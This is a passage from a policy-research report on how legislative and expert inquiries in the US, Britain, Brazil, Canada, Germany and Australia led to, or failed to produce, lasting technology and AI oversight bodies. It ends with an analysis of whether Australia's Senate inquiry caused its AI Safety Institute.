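| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Licenses advanced models before release, also with independent verifiers | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
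| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Sets safety standards and places government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft of 2 December, not yet introduced |

The SAFE AI Act would give the most power to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act would put into law roughly what the Trump administration already does, which might make it easier for the president to sign.

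The three bills have little time, because any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, so the December texts are best understood as opening proposals for 2027. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature. Bills can also stall after clearing committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

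The sponsors have been unusually open to help with the wording. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte first released a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In a July commentary, *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The sponsors spent seven weeks on comments from outside groups, narrowed the override of state laws and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

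On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and many others in a letter to the Senate's leaders. They asked for standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act also met the demand for government standards, but the FRONTIER Act still did not.

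Researchers don't deserve all the credit for these changes. State politicians had their own reasons to defend their laws, and a summer of AI incidents and an election came between the first and last drafts. But the changes were close to what researchers had publicly asked for, and no one can show the same for the proposed British regulator.

The stronger text may have lost votes. Obernolte led the July version with Trahan but has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking. A researcher who pushes for a tougher clause should find out whose support it would lose, especially in the Senate, where the sponsors need at least four votes from the other party.

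For now the SAFE AI Act is the easiest to influence, because its sponsors have not fixed the text. They released an outline on 19 November and the draft less than two weeks later, as Targeted News Service recorded. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer asked experts for further comments on the bill. Experts could comment on the timetable, which would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once but delay most of the act for 18 months. If it became law in June 2027, companies would have until December 2028 to comply.

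A new law would also not pay for the regulator. Congress normally authorises a body in one act and funds it each year in a separate appropriations act, which a different committee writes. A hostile majority can cut the budget without changing the law. Researchers who helped pass a bill therefore have to make the case again to the appropriations committees, probably every year.

### Brazil's commission of jurists

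Brazil's Senate gave experts a more direct role. In February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to replace three existing AI bills with a single text. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on one of the country's highest courts, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The commission took written evidence, held public hearings and, that December, delivered a report of more than 900 pages with a complete draft law. Pacheco introduced the draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023.

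The jurists' draft sorted AI systems by risk, banned a few uses, gave rights to people affected by automated decisions and required impact assessments for high-risk systems. The Senate kept these main features but changed much else. A committee of senators spent more than a year on the bill and produced several new versions. The jurists had proposed letting research bodies and some others mine copyrighted works for data, while the senators' text would make AI developers pay the owners of works they use for training. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024.

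The oversight system changed too. The jurists had let the government choose the responsible authority. The Senate instead proposed a national system for AI regulation and governance, coordinated by the existing data protection authority. Regulators for industries such as banking and health would keep control of AI in their own fields, and the coordinator would cover areas that had no regulator. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation. For Britain, this model would fall between a single AI regulator and the present arrangement. It is cheaper than a new agency because the coordinator already has staff and a legal basis.

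Even a full draft law was not enough in Brazil, where the constitution lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise federal agencies. Opponents could therefore challenge a system that senators had designed, and in December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill to establish it. The main bill had reached the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025. A special committee there had hoped to vote on it that year, but at the end of 2025, three years after the jurists had finished, the main bill was still in committee.

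The choice of experts also affected the result. All 18 members were specialists in law, and computer scientists took part mainly as witnesses. Such a commission is well suited to producing clear definitions and enforceable rights, but it is less likely to know how to test whether a model resists human control. AI risk researchers who hear of a similar plan elsewhere should try to get a technical member appointed before the commission first meets, because after that they can only give evidence.

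### Speed, control and durability

| | Ministers act on a recommendation (Britain) | A committee writes the law (United States, 1945–46) | Experts draft the law (Brazil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 27 months from the start of the Commons science inquiry to a promise of legislation, and no bill after almost two more years | 9 months from committee to law, 14 to a working commission | 10 months to a draft, 34 to a Senate vote |
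| Researchers' control of the text | Low, because officials write it | Considerable while the committee was drafting, less once members began to amend | High for the jurists' draft, low afterwards |
| Durability | Ministers can close the AI Security Institute, though it has lasted three years | The commission lasted 28 years | Not yet tested, but an existing regulator would coordinate the system |

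There is only one case for each route, so these figures can't show that one is generally faster. The American case was also chosen because it succeeded. Most bills in Congress fail, and a fair comparison would include them. British ministers wanted a testing institute in 2023 and set one up within months. Speed seems to depend more on whether the head of government wants the body than on who drafts the law. Truman's change of mind, for example, helped McMahon a great deal.

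The routes differ less than they appear to in how much control they give experts over the text. Experts had the most say in Brazil, where they wrote every clause, but elected politicians then had years to rewrite their work. Newman and Condon shared the first draft with senators and lost only part of it, perhaps because the whole process took only nine months. Long delays give opponents more chances to amend the text, so researchers should consider how soon the legislature will vote as well as who writes the draft.

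Researchers can combine the methods to some extent. Rijo points out that the human rights committee did not draft clauses for its AI bill, so a group of British lawyers and AI researchers could write them without waiting to be asked. A peer could offer the relevant ones as amendments, and the rest would be ready if a minister ever found time for a bill. Drafting them would take a small team a few months, and the clauses would stay usable for years if the team left the technical thresholds to regulations.

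A statute is the best protection against a minister who wants to close a body, but it does little to stop the body from drifting from its purpose. The Atomic Energy Commission spent decades promoting the industry it was supposed to regulate, and the law required it to do both. Anyone drafting a bill for an AI regulator should leave promoting the industry out of the regulator's duties and require an independent review after about five years, while some of the people who wrote the bill can still give evidence.

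## Technology inquiries that left no lasting body

Several technology bodies that legislators proposed in Britain, Europe and North America never opened, and others closed after a few years or decades. The causes were mostly ordinary: ministers pointed to someone else's review, a parliament ended before a bill passed, a board could not agree on a chair, or a new majority cut the budget. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to know where a proposal is likely to fail.

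### Refused and replaced by something weaker

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI. It had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, but the government could not produce one. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), records 67 submissions. Four groups that worked on extreme risks, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, sent a joint submission. They suggested a "Warnock-Style" commission, modelled on the inquiry that led to Britain's law on fertility treatment. Nesta, an innovation foundation, wanted a machine intelligence commission with powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which the government had already abolished.

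On 12 October 2016 the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute. The commission would set principles for developing and using AI, advise ministers on any regulation, and include philosophers and members of the public as well as computer scientists. The committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field, so it proposed an advisory body with no power over companies. It had taken about seven months to turn evidence from AI risk researchers into a recommendation.

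The government replied on 16 January 2017, about a month late by the dates in UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. It said that two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy, were already working on the subject. The co-chairs of that project welcomed the reply the next day in a statement published by the Royal Society (2017). But the academies' June report was mainly about data. In a 2018 report on algorithms, published by UK Parliament, the committee complained that the academies had not tackled algorithms more generally.

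In November 2017, ten months after turning down the commission, the government announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to advise it on the governance of data and AI. The centre's job was close to what the committee had proposed, which makes this a case of delayed adoption, but the committee may not deserve the credit. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) attributed the centre partly to a recommendation from the academies' project, which ministers had given as a reason for turning down the commission. A researcher whose proposal is turned down because of another review should send their evidence to that review as well.

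The committee had also heard about a leadership council on robotics that the government promised but never created. A group of academics and industrialists asked for the council in 2014. Greg Clark, then the science minister, agreed in March 2015 and told officials to set it up. A general election followed in May. Rob Buckingham, one of the group, told the committee that the council "did not happen" because of a change of government and a slight change of direction. Clark later chaired the same committee, and its 2024 report on AI also reached ministers just before an election.

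The CDEI opened in 2018, and ministers said they would put it on a statutory footing "in due course". The committee wanted the law to require an annual report to Parliament, but no law followed. A former senior official quoted in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* said staff had assumed the centre would become independent of ministers, but in 2023 the government brought it entirely inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By then the centre had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. The official said ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing".

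The centre then disappeared in stages:

- In September 2023 its board of eight outside experts ended without an announcement. Camrose (2023), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, told Parliament that the members' fixed terms had run out.
- In February 2024 the UK government (2024) renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.
- In January 2025 the department divided the unit's staff among three other teams, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explains.

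A minister, Murray (2025), later said in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the new name had not changed the centre's remit. That seems fair, and some of its work continued. The team responsible for its algorithmic transparency standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use, moved to the Government Digital Service. But the government lost a group of outsiders who could give advice that ministers had not requested, and it no longer had anyone whose job was to look at the whole subject.

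The shorter-lived AI Council came from a review the government commissioned in 2017, not from the committee, and ministers set it up in 2019. The UK government's *AI Council* describes it as a non-statutory committee whose aims included advising on policy and countering negative perceptions of AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the government promised to review the council's role. Carter's *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council* also mentions a report in which Tony Blair and William Hague called for its dissolution. The council last met on 21 June, and on 7 July the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) announced that its members' terms were ending and that a wider pool of advisers would replace them.

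Both groups of advisers ended when their members' terms ran out and nobody appointed successors. This happened as Rishi Sunak was putting £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair of the CDEI's board and a member of the AI Council, objected that the taskforce's interest in future superhuman AI was a misleading way to frame the problem. In 2023, some researchers concerned with algorithms in welfare and policing lost their institution while those concerned with catastrophic risk gained a much stronger one.

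The European Parliament made a larger request, with a similar result. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February based on a report by its legal affairs committee, asked the European Commission to consider designating a European agency for robotics and AI. The agency would have its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts, and might run a register of advanced robots. Sources differ on the vote count. European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 to 138, and EU Reporter's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives 396 to 123.

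Only the Commission can normally propose EU laws, so the Parliament could not create the agency itself. It asked the Commission to "consider" one, which the Commission could do without proposing it. EU Reporter noted that the Commission could refuse the request but had to give reasons. The Commission did not propose an agency. In 2018 it appointed a temporary group of 52 experts, and in 2021 it proposed the AI Act with a board of national officials.

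The Parliament had much more influence once there was a bill to amend. In 2023 it voted for an independent AI office with its own legal personality. In January 2024 the Commission created the European AI Office, but within one of its own departments. The AI Act gives the Commission powers over the developers of general-purpose models, and the office carries out that work. Seven years after the resolution, the EU had a body with less independence than the Parliament wanted but stronger powers than the agency proposed in 2017 would have had. It is hard to call this outcome a failure, although the resolution would have looked like one after three years.

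### Lost when a parliament ended

Canada's proposal came from the government, which introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. The bill's third part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and let the industry minister designate a senior department official as AI and data commissioner. The House of Commons sent the bill to its industry committee in April 2023, and hearings began that September.

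Witnesses criticised the commissioner's lack of independence, because the commissioner would work for the industry minister, who was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The bill also left its most important definitions to later regulations. It predated ChatGPT, and in November 2023, 17 months after introducing it, the minister sent the committee extensive amendments, some of which covered general-purpose systems and strengthened the commissioner.

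The committee was still going through the bill when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, the day Justin Trudeau announced he would resign as prime minister. Every unfinished government bill lapsed. After an election in April, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would not bring the act back in the same form.

Timing alone does not explain the bill's failure, since it had been in Parliament for two and a half years. The bill's other two parts dealt with privacy, so disagreements about privacy law also delayed the commissioner. The government had drafted the AI part with little public consultation, so the argument about its basic design took place in committee. Amendments that arrive after hearings have started also give members a good reason to question the same witnesses again.

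In November 2024, the government had launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years, which did not require an act. Canada therefore kept the body created by the executive and lost the proposed statutory commissioner, which would have had legal protection only once the proposal became law.

### Deadlocked by party conflict

In 1982 Al Gore, then a congressman, held hearings on human genetic engineering and later proposed a commission to follow the subject. Congress instead created a Biomedical Ethics Board in the Health Research Extension Act of 1985, which it passed over President Reagan's veto. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party. They were to appoint a 14-member committee of experts to report on subjects such as genetic engineering and fetal research.

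The board took more than two years to choose the experts, who first met in September 1988. The board's members were divided over abortion, which was relevant to much of the agenda, and could not agree on a chair. Congress withheld money until they did. The expert committee closed in 1989 after two meetings, without publishing a report.

Other bodies have worked despite an even split between the parties. The board of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, also had six members from each party, and the office operated for two decades. The House AI task force of 2024 was evenly split too and still produced a report. The difference was probably the subject of abortion. Members of Congress had firm positions on it that their voters knew about, and neither party could let the other choose the experts.

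AI has not divided American parties nearly as much, but that could change if one party came to see an institute as a tool for censoring models or protecting large companies. To prepare for this, a bill could easily alternate the chair between the parties and have an existing official make any appointments the board has not made within 90 days.

### Created, then abolished

Until it closed, the Office of Technology Assessment was one of the clearest successes to come out of a committee inquiry. A House science subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, held hearings over several years in the late 1960s on how Congress could foresee the effects of new technology. It commissioned studies from the national academies, and Daddario introduced a bill. Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, and the office began work in 1974. It wrote more than 700 reports for Congress,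 on subjects from nuclear war to acid rain.

Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending too. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, around 0.0015 per cent of federal spending. Closing it made no real difference to the deficit, but it was one of the few whole organisations that Congress could close by itself. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led an attempt to keep a smaller version, and the House narrowly supported him. The final budget contained only enough money to shut the office, and it closed in September 1995.

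The office's defenders usually say that Congress acted out of ignorance or hostility to science. They are partly right, since conservatives had resented the office's sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plan. But the office also had weaknesses. Its studies often took more than a year, by which time the relevant vote might be over, and it worked mainly for committee chairs, who could pass on a request from the senior opposition member. Republicans had been in the minority in the House for 40 years, so few of them had ever chaired a committee, and the 73 newly elected Republicans had never used the office.

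Congress never repealed the 1972 act, which still provides for an office with a board and a director, but it has not funded one since 1995. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science team that does some of the same work.

Britain's Human Genetics Commission took longer to create. In July 1995 the Commons science committee published *Human Genetics: The Science and its Consequences*, which recommended a commission to oversee the field. The government declined in January 1996 and offered a smaller committee on genetic testing. The science committee took more evidence and criticised the reply, and in December 1996 ministers set up a Human Genetics Advisory Commission. Labour, which had since come to power, reviewed the government's biotechnology advisory groups in 1999 and merged several of them into the Human Genetics Commission,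 roughly the body the committee had requested four and a half years earlier.

The commission had no powers of its own, but some of its proposals were adopted. In 2001 it called for a moratorium on insurers' use of genetic test results, and insurers agreed to one that year. It also proposed making it a crime to test someone's DNA without consent, which Parliament did in 2004. The coalition government that took office in 2010 reviewed hundreds of public bodies to save money and make ministers more directly accountable. It closed the commission in 2012 and gave part of its work to an expert committee inside the health department.

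One recommendation led to twelve years of useful advice, and someone who had campaigned for the commission in 1995 could reasonably be satisfied with that. Twelve years is less satisfactory when the danger is still growing, because an institution that tests AI models would presumably have more to do in its thirteenth year than in its first.

### A parliamentary office that lasted

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office since 1990. Christian Democrats first proposed one in 1973, when they were in opposition, but the governing parties were not interested. Some positions shifted after the change of government in 1982. Parties in power were reluctant to pay for expert criticism of their own policies, a problem for any such proposal.

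In 1985 the Bundestag set up an Enquete commission on the subject, a temporary inquiry in which both MPs and outside experts sit as members, so the experts help write the recommendations instead of only giving evidence. A second commission continued the work after the 1987 election. In 1989 the Bundestag agreed to a trial, and a research centre in Karlsruhe began running the office the following year. The Bundestag made the office permanent in 1993, after members had seen its reports.

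The office is small, with a budget of roughly €2 million a year, and its researchers work for the Karlsruhe institute, not for parliament. The Bundestag's research committee decides what the office studies, and each party group appoints a member to follow the projects. The parties try to agree on topics, so an opposition party can get a study of a question that interests it. The office has survived under all four chancellors since Helmut Kohl.

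| | Main users | Cost | Legal footing | What happened when power changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Committee chairs | About $22 million a year | Act of Congress | New majority cut all funding after 21 years of work |
| Human Genetics Commission | Health ministers | A small secretariat in the health department | Executive-created | New government closed it after 12 years |
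| CDEI | Ministers and departments | £9 million at launch | Executive-created | Successive ministers lost interest; divided after 6 years |
| Bundestag office | All party groups | About €2 million a year | Rules of procedure and a renewable contract | No closure in 36 years |

The pattern of who used each office fits these results better than its legal basis does. In Germany, opposition parties used the office before they came to power, while the three bodies that closed depended on people who could lose or change jobs. The American office had the strongest legal basis, and the German office has one of the weakest, since the Bundestag could let the contract end.

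Cost may also have mattered, because a small contract is a less tempting target than an organisation with its own building. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and Germany's coalition governments may make its parties more willing to share an office. The German office only writes reports, so nobody knows whether its arrangement would protect a body that could delay a company's product release.

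A researcher could easily copy the trial period from the German method. It lets sceptical members use a body before they have to defend its permanent budget, but it also gives opponents a fixed date on which to end the body.

### How long public bodies usually last

Researchers once thought that governments rarely closed their organisations. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148 (85 per cent) still existed in 1973.

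David Lewis reached a very different result in 2002, finding that 62 per cent of US agencies created from 1946 onwards had ended by 1997. Much of the difference comes from the method. Kaufman compared two dates 50 years apart, so his figures would not include an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940. Agencies that already existed in 1923 had also survived their first years, which may be the most dangerous. Lewis's figure is the better guide for a proposed AI body because he followed agencies from their creation. He also found that agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents came to power.

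There are two main British studies. Oliver James and colleagues examined executive agencies, which run services for departments, between 1989 and 2012, and found that turnover among the politicians in charge put agencies at risk. Stephen Greasley and Chris Hanretty studied a wider set of public bodies between 1985 and 2008, and found evidence that bodies lasted longer when their purpose was to make a government's commitments credible. Unlike most advisory councils, a regulator serves this purpose, because investors or the public may not trust a minister to leave prices or safety rules alone before an election.

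These findings fit the British AI bodies fairly well. The CDEI worked under seven secretaries of state in about five years, and neither it nor the AI Council made any promise credible. But most of the bodies in these studies had nothing to do with new technology, and executive agencies, such as the one that licenses drivers, have many customers who would notice a closure.

A small annual risk of closure adds up over time. If a body has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year (an invented figure), it has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years and a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20. At 10 per cent a year, those chances fall to 35 and 12 per cent.

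The CDEI's closing date also depends on what counts as closing. It was renamed in 2024 but was arguably still the same body. By February 2025 its staff were still at work, but the body had effectively ceased to exist. A study that tracked names would date the closure to 2024, while one that tracked functions might count the CDEI as still open today.

### What a statute protects against

In 2010, as part of a review of public bodies, Britain's coalition government planned to abolish both the Human Genetics Commission and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics under the 1990 act that followed the Warnock inquiry. Both worked in the same field under the same health ministers. The commission had not been set up by statute, and it closed. Closing the authority required consulting the public and passing legislation, and in January 2013 the government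 decided to keep it.

The statute gave the authority's defenders more than two years to make their case, but it may not be what saved the authority. Clinics need a licence to operate, so if the authority had closed, another body would have had to issue the licences. Nobody needed the Human Genetics Commission's permission to do anything. A body with a necessary job is more likely to have a statute and is also harder to close, so one pair of cases cannot separate the effect of the statute from the effect of the job.

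A statute stops a minister from ending a body quietly, as happened to the CDEI, and makes it less vulnerable when ministers reorganise departments. Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT in July 2026, just over three years after Sunak created it. Dunlop writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute, so its future depended on Burnham. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that he moved it to the Cabinet Office. A less interested prime minister could have divided it among several teams.

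There are several things a statute does not prevent:

- A legislature can stop paying for the body, as Congress did in 1995.
- Politicians can fail to appoint anyone, as the Biomedical Ethics Board did.
- A new majority can repeal the act. In Britain the Public Bodies Act 2011 even let ministers abolish some statutory bodies by order, with a vote in each house but no new act.
- Ministers can change the body's priorities through its budget and its senior appointments.

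A levy on developers or a budget fixed for several years would reduce the first danger, and default rules for appointments would reduce the second. These measures wouldn't do much to stop a determined majority, and perhaps a democracy shouldn't have measures that could.

A body that needs an act is better protected from closure but less likely to be created. Suppose, with invented closure rates, that an executive-created body opens as soon as the request is accepted and has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year. It would work for an average of about 6.5 of the next ten years. A statutory body that opens three years later and has a 3 per cent chance of closing each year would work for about 6.4. Multiplying by the British acceptance rates gives an expected 2.2 years of work from requesting the executive-created body (34 per cent, the rate for medium changes) and 0.9 from requesting the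 statutory one (14 per cent, the rate for large changes). The statutory body would therefore have to do about two and a half times as much good each year to be the better request.

That calculation overstates both, because governments do not carry out everything they accept. It also treats the choice as final, when a body can start without an act and get one later. In practice, the act often never follows. Ministers promised a statutory footing to the CDEI in 2018 and to the AI Security Institute in 2025, but delivered neither. The best time to insist on an act is probably when ministers need the body most, rather than after it has run well without one.

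### Early signs of failure

Most of these failures gave some warning, often months or years ahead.

| What goes wrong | Early sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers decline without saying no | The reply points to another organisation's review | Commission on AI, 2017 |
| A promise lapses | No date, no named official, and an election is close | Robotics leadership council, 2015 |
| A bill runs out of time | The minister is still rewriting it after hearings have begun | Canada, 2023 |
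| Parties deadlock | Posts stay empty for months after the law passes | Biomedical Ethics Board, 1986–88 |
| Advisers' terms run out | Nobody advertises for successors, or ministers announce a review of the body's role | AI Council and CDEI, 2023 |
| A newer body takes over | It covers a similar subject, has more money and is closer to the prime minister | CDEI, 2023 |
| A new majority cuts the budget | Opposition members rarely use the body | Office of Technology Assessment, before 1995 |

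Several of these signs are easy to check. Appointment notices usually give the length of a term, so a researcher can work out when members' terms end and, six months before then, ask an MP to put a written question about replacements. The government did not announce the end of the AI Council until two weeks after its last meeting. A researcher can also find out fairly easily who uses a body by reading its list of projects. If every request comes from one party or one minister, the body's staff should offer briefings to other parties and ministers while the body is still popular.

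The best time to ask for a date and a named official is the week a minister makes a promise. Ministers sometimes change their minds, as Australia's did when they abandoned a planned AI advisory body, and outsiders may be able to do little about it.

The signs also produce false alarms. Like the CDEI, Britain's AI Security Institute has been renamed and promised a statute that it has not received, and its parent department no longer exists. But it has far more money and technical staff than the CDEI had, and the prime minister reads its letters aloud to MPs. Those are good reasons to think it is safer, at least while Burnham is in office.

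The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is newer than the institute and closer to Downing Street. This may be harmless, since the two have different jobs. It would be more worrying if the taskforce began hiring its own people to test models.

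## Did the Senate inquiry cause Australia's AI Safety Institute?

The Senate inquiry may have made Australia's AI Safety Institute somewhat more likely, but Australia would probably have created one anyway. The government announced the institute in November 2025, a year after the Senate committee published its report on AI. The charity Good Ancestors had asked the committee for an institute, and one committee member, Senator David Pocock, had asked the government to fund one.

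### Five tests of influence

Nobody can rerun Australian politics without the inquiry, so the evidence has to be indirect. Five tests are useful in this case and in most others:

1. Order of events: the request has to come before the decision.
2. Match of wording: the new body should resemble what witnesses or the committee asked for, ideally in details that nobody else was proposing.
3. Testimony of insiders: ministers, officials or advisers may explain what persuaded them.
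4. Rival causes: something else may explain the decision as well or better.
5. What would probably have happened anyway: similar countries without such an inquiry give some idea.

Some tests are stronger than others. In a 1997 guide to research methods, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished "hoop" tests from "smoking-gun" tests. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, such as whether events happened in the right order, but many false ones pass too. False explanations rarely pass a smoking-gun test, though a true one may fail it. A briefing in which officials told the minister to create the institute because of the Senate committee would be a smoking gun.

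The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how many times more likely it would be if the inquiry had helped cause the institute than if it had not. Evidence that would be about equally likely either way is very weak, however well it fits an account in which the inquiry mattered.

### The request reaches the Senate in 2024

Australia had made international promises about AI safety before the committee heard from Good Ancestors. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it joined nine other countries and the European Union in a declaration supporting participants' efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions.

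The Senate committee held a hearing in Sydney the same day. According to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings between May and September. Its terms of reference included "emerging international approaches to mitigating AI risks", so it could consider a proposal to copy Britain's institute.

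The charity Good Ancestors built its submission, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, around a proposal for an institute that would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on their safety and work with similar bodies abroad. It also asked for changes to Australia's biosecurity import rules that would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen it for safety.

Greg Sadler, who runs the charity, gave evidence on 16 August. He praised the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, but said that promoting adoption competed with safety. He asked for "an Australian AI safety institute on the UK model" to study the risks of frontier systems.

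The committee did not adopt the idea. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), the online version of the committee's report, lists 13 recommendations:

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| A new act to regulate high-risk AI, and what it should cover | 1–3 |
| Support for Australian AI development | 4 |
| Workers' rights, safety and consultation | 5–7 |
| Copyright and payment for creative workers | 8–10 |
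| Automated decisions, including those in government services | 11–12 |
| Growth of data centres and other infrastructure | 13 |

The Senate inquiry did not recommend a safety institute. The only new body it proposed, in recommendation 12, would monitor automated decisions in government services. That idea came from the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments that people often did not owe.

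The committee's report has four paragraphs on frontier models and catastrophic risks, and two of them cite a submission by the charity Good Ancestors for what Australia had agreed to at Bletchley. The committee used the submission to describe the problem but did not adopt its main remedy.

One possible reason is that the government had already planned another body. In its 2024–25 budget, it had promised a permanent AI Advisory Body to advise on AI capability and rules for high-risk uses, as part of a A$39.9 million package. The advisory body would not have tested models, but members may have thought one new body was enough. The institute may also have mattered less to them than copyright and work, the subjects of six recommendations.

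### One senator's comments

Four of the committee's six members attached their own views to the report. Pocock, an independent from Canberra, supported all 13 recommendations but thought some should "go further, faster". *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) quoted Sadler's evidence and made four recommendations. The third was that the government "fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget".

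Although the majority was not persuaded, Sadler needed only one senator to get the request printed with a specific deadline and put to the government for a reply. But such requests rarely succeed, as Monk found.

The two members from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds did not rule out an AI act but wanted one only where changes to existing laws could not fill the gap. They quoted industry groups that warned about red tape. They also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace" and named cyber security and national security among the greatest risks.

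The dissenting senators' replies to the 13 recommendations do not mention an institute, but one that tests models without regulating anyone fits their position fairly well, since it deals with security risks and creates no red tape. A government that wanted a safety measure with little opposition could have worked this out from the dissent, though there is no evidence that the Australian government did.

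### From the report to the announcement

Good Ancestors took its request to the Treasury in January 2025. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* asks for A$8–50 million a year and makes a mostly economic case. AI could add A$45–600 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, but 69 per cent of Australians were worried about its safety, the highest share in the world. The submission argues that an institute would speed up adoption by increasing trust.

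The charity pointed out that the cost was at most about 0.1 per cent of the possible benefit. This comparison is too generous, because most of the benefit would arrive with or without an institute. On the lowest estimate of the benefit, an institute costing A$8 million a year would pay for itself if it added about 0.02 per cent. That is small enough to make the case plausible, though nobody has measured whether a testing institute changes public trust.

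The next federal budget, in March 2025, contained no money for an institute, so the government missed Pocock's deadline. Before the May election, the campaign Australians for AI Safety called for an institute and an AI act in an open letter. Labor won, and Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. Husic had proposed mandatory "guardrails", legal requirements for high-risk AI. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing that plan.

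Ayres announced the institute on 25 November. A week later the government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws instead of a new AI act. At about the same time it abandoned the permanent advisory body it had budgeted for in 2024. Much of that body's job would have been to advise on rules for high-risk AI, so it would have had less to do once ministers had decided against an AI act.

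The Australian Government did not reply to the committee until 1 April 2026, four months after announcing the institute.

### Order and wording

The inquiry passes the first test, because Good Ancestors and Pocock both made their requests a year or more before the announcement. But the commitment Australia made in the Seoul declaration also passes, because Australia signed it about three months before Sadler gave evidence.

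The timing is also slight evidence against Pocock's influence. The March budget was the obvious place for ministers to act on his recommendation, but they acted only after an election and a change of minister. Still, departments can take longer than four months to design a new body, and his advice may have helped in November even if it didn't persuade ministers in March.

The wording looks like better evidence at first:

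| Function | Good Ancestors, 2024 | Australian Government, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate advanced AI systems | Monitor and test frontier AI models |
| Research | Drive research on frontier safety | Set research priorities and join research partnerships |
| Cooperation | Work with institutes abroad | Work with the international network of institutes |
| Advice | Not among the three main functions | Help ministers and regulators keep laws up to date |

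The first three rows match closely. However, Britain's institute had published nearly the same three functions in 2023, and Sadler had openly asked for the British model, so the government and the charity could have produced similar lists by each copying Britain. The government put advice first when it described the institute's role, but the charity had not emphasised that function.

A more unusual request would be a better test of a submission's influence. Good Ancestors' proposal on synthetic DNA named a specific set of import rules, and few other people were likely to suggest the same change. If the government had made that change, the submission would be a plausible source. In its response, the government mentioned only that the home affairs department was coordinating a group on synthetic biology and AI.

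The argument about trust doesn't help show that the inquiry caused the institute either. The government wrote in 2026 that preventing harm was essential to public confidence, much as Good Ancestors had told the Treasury. But it had already said in its June 2023 discussion paper, before the inquiry existed, that low trust was holding back adoption.

### What ministers have said

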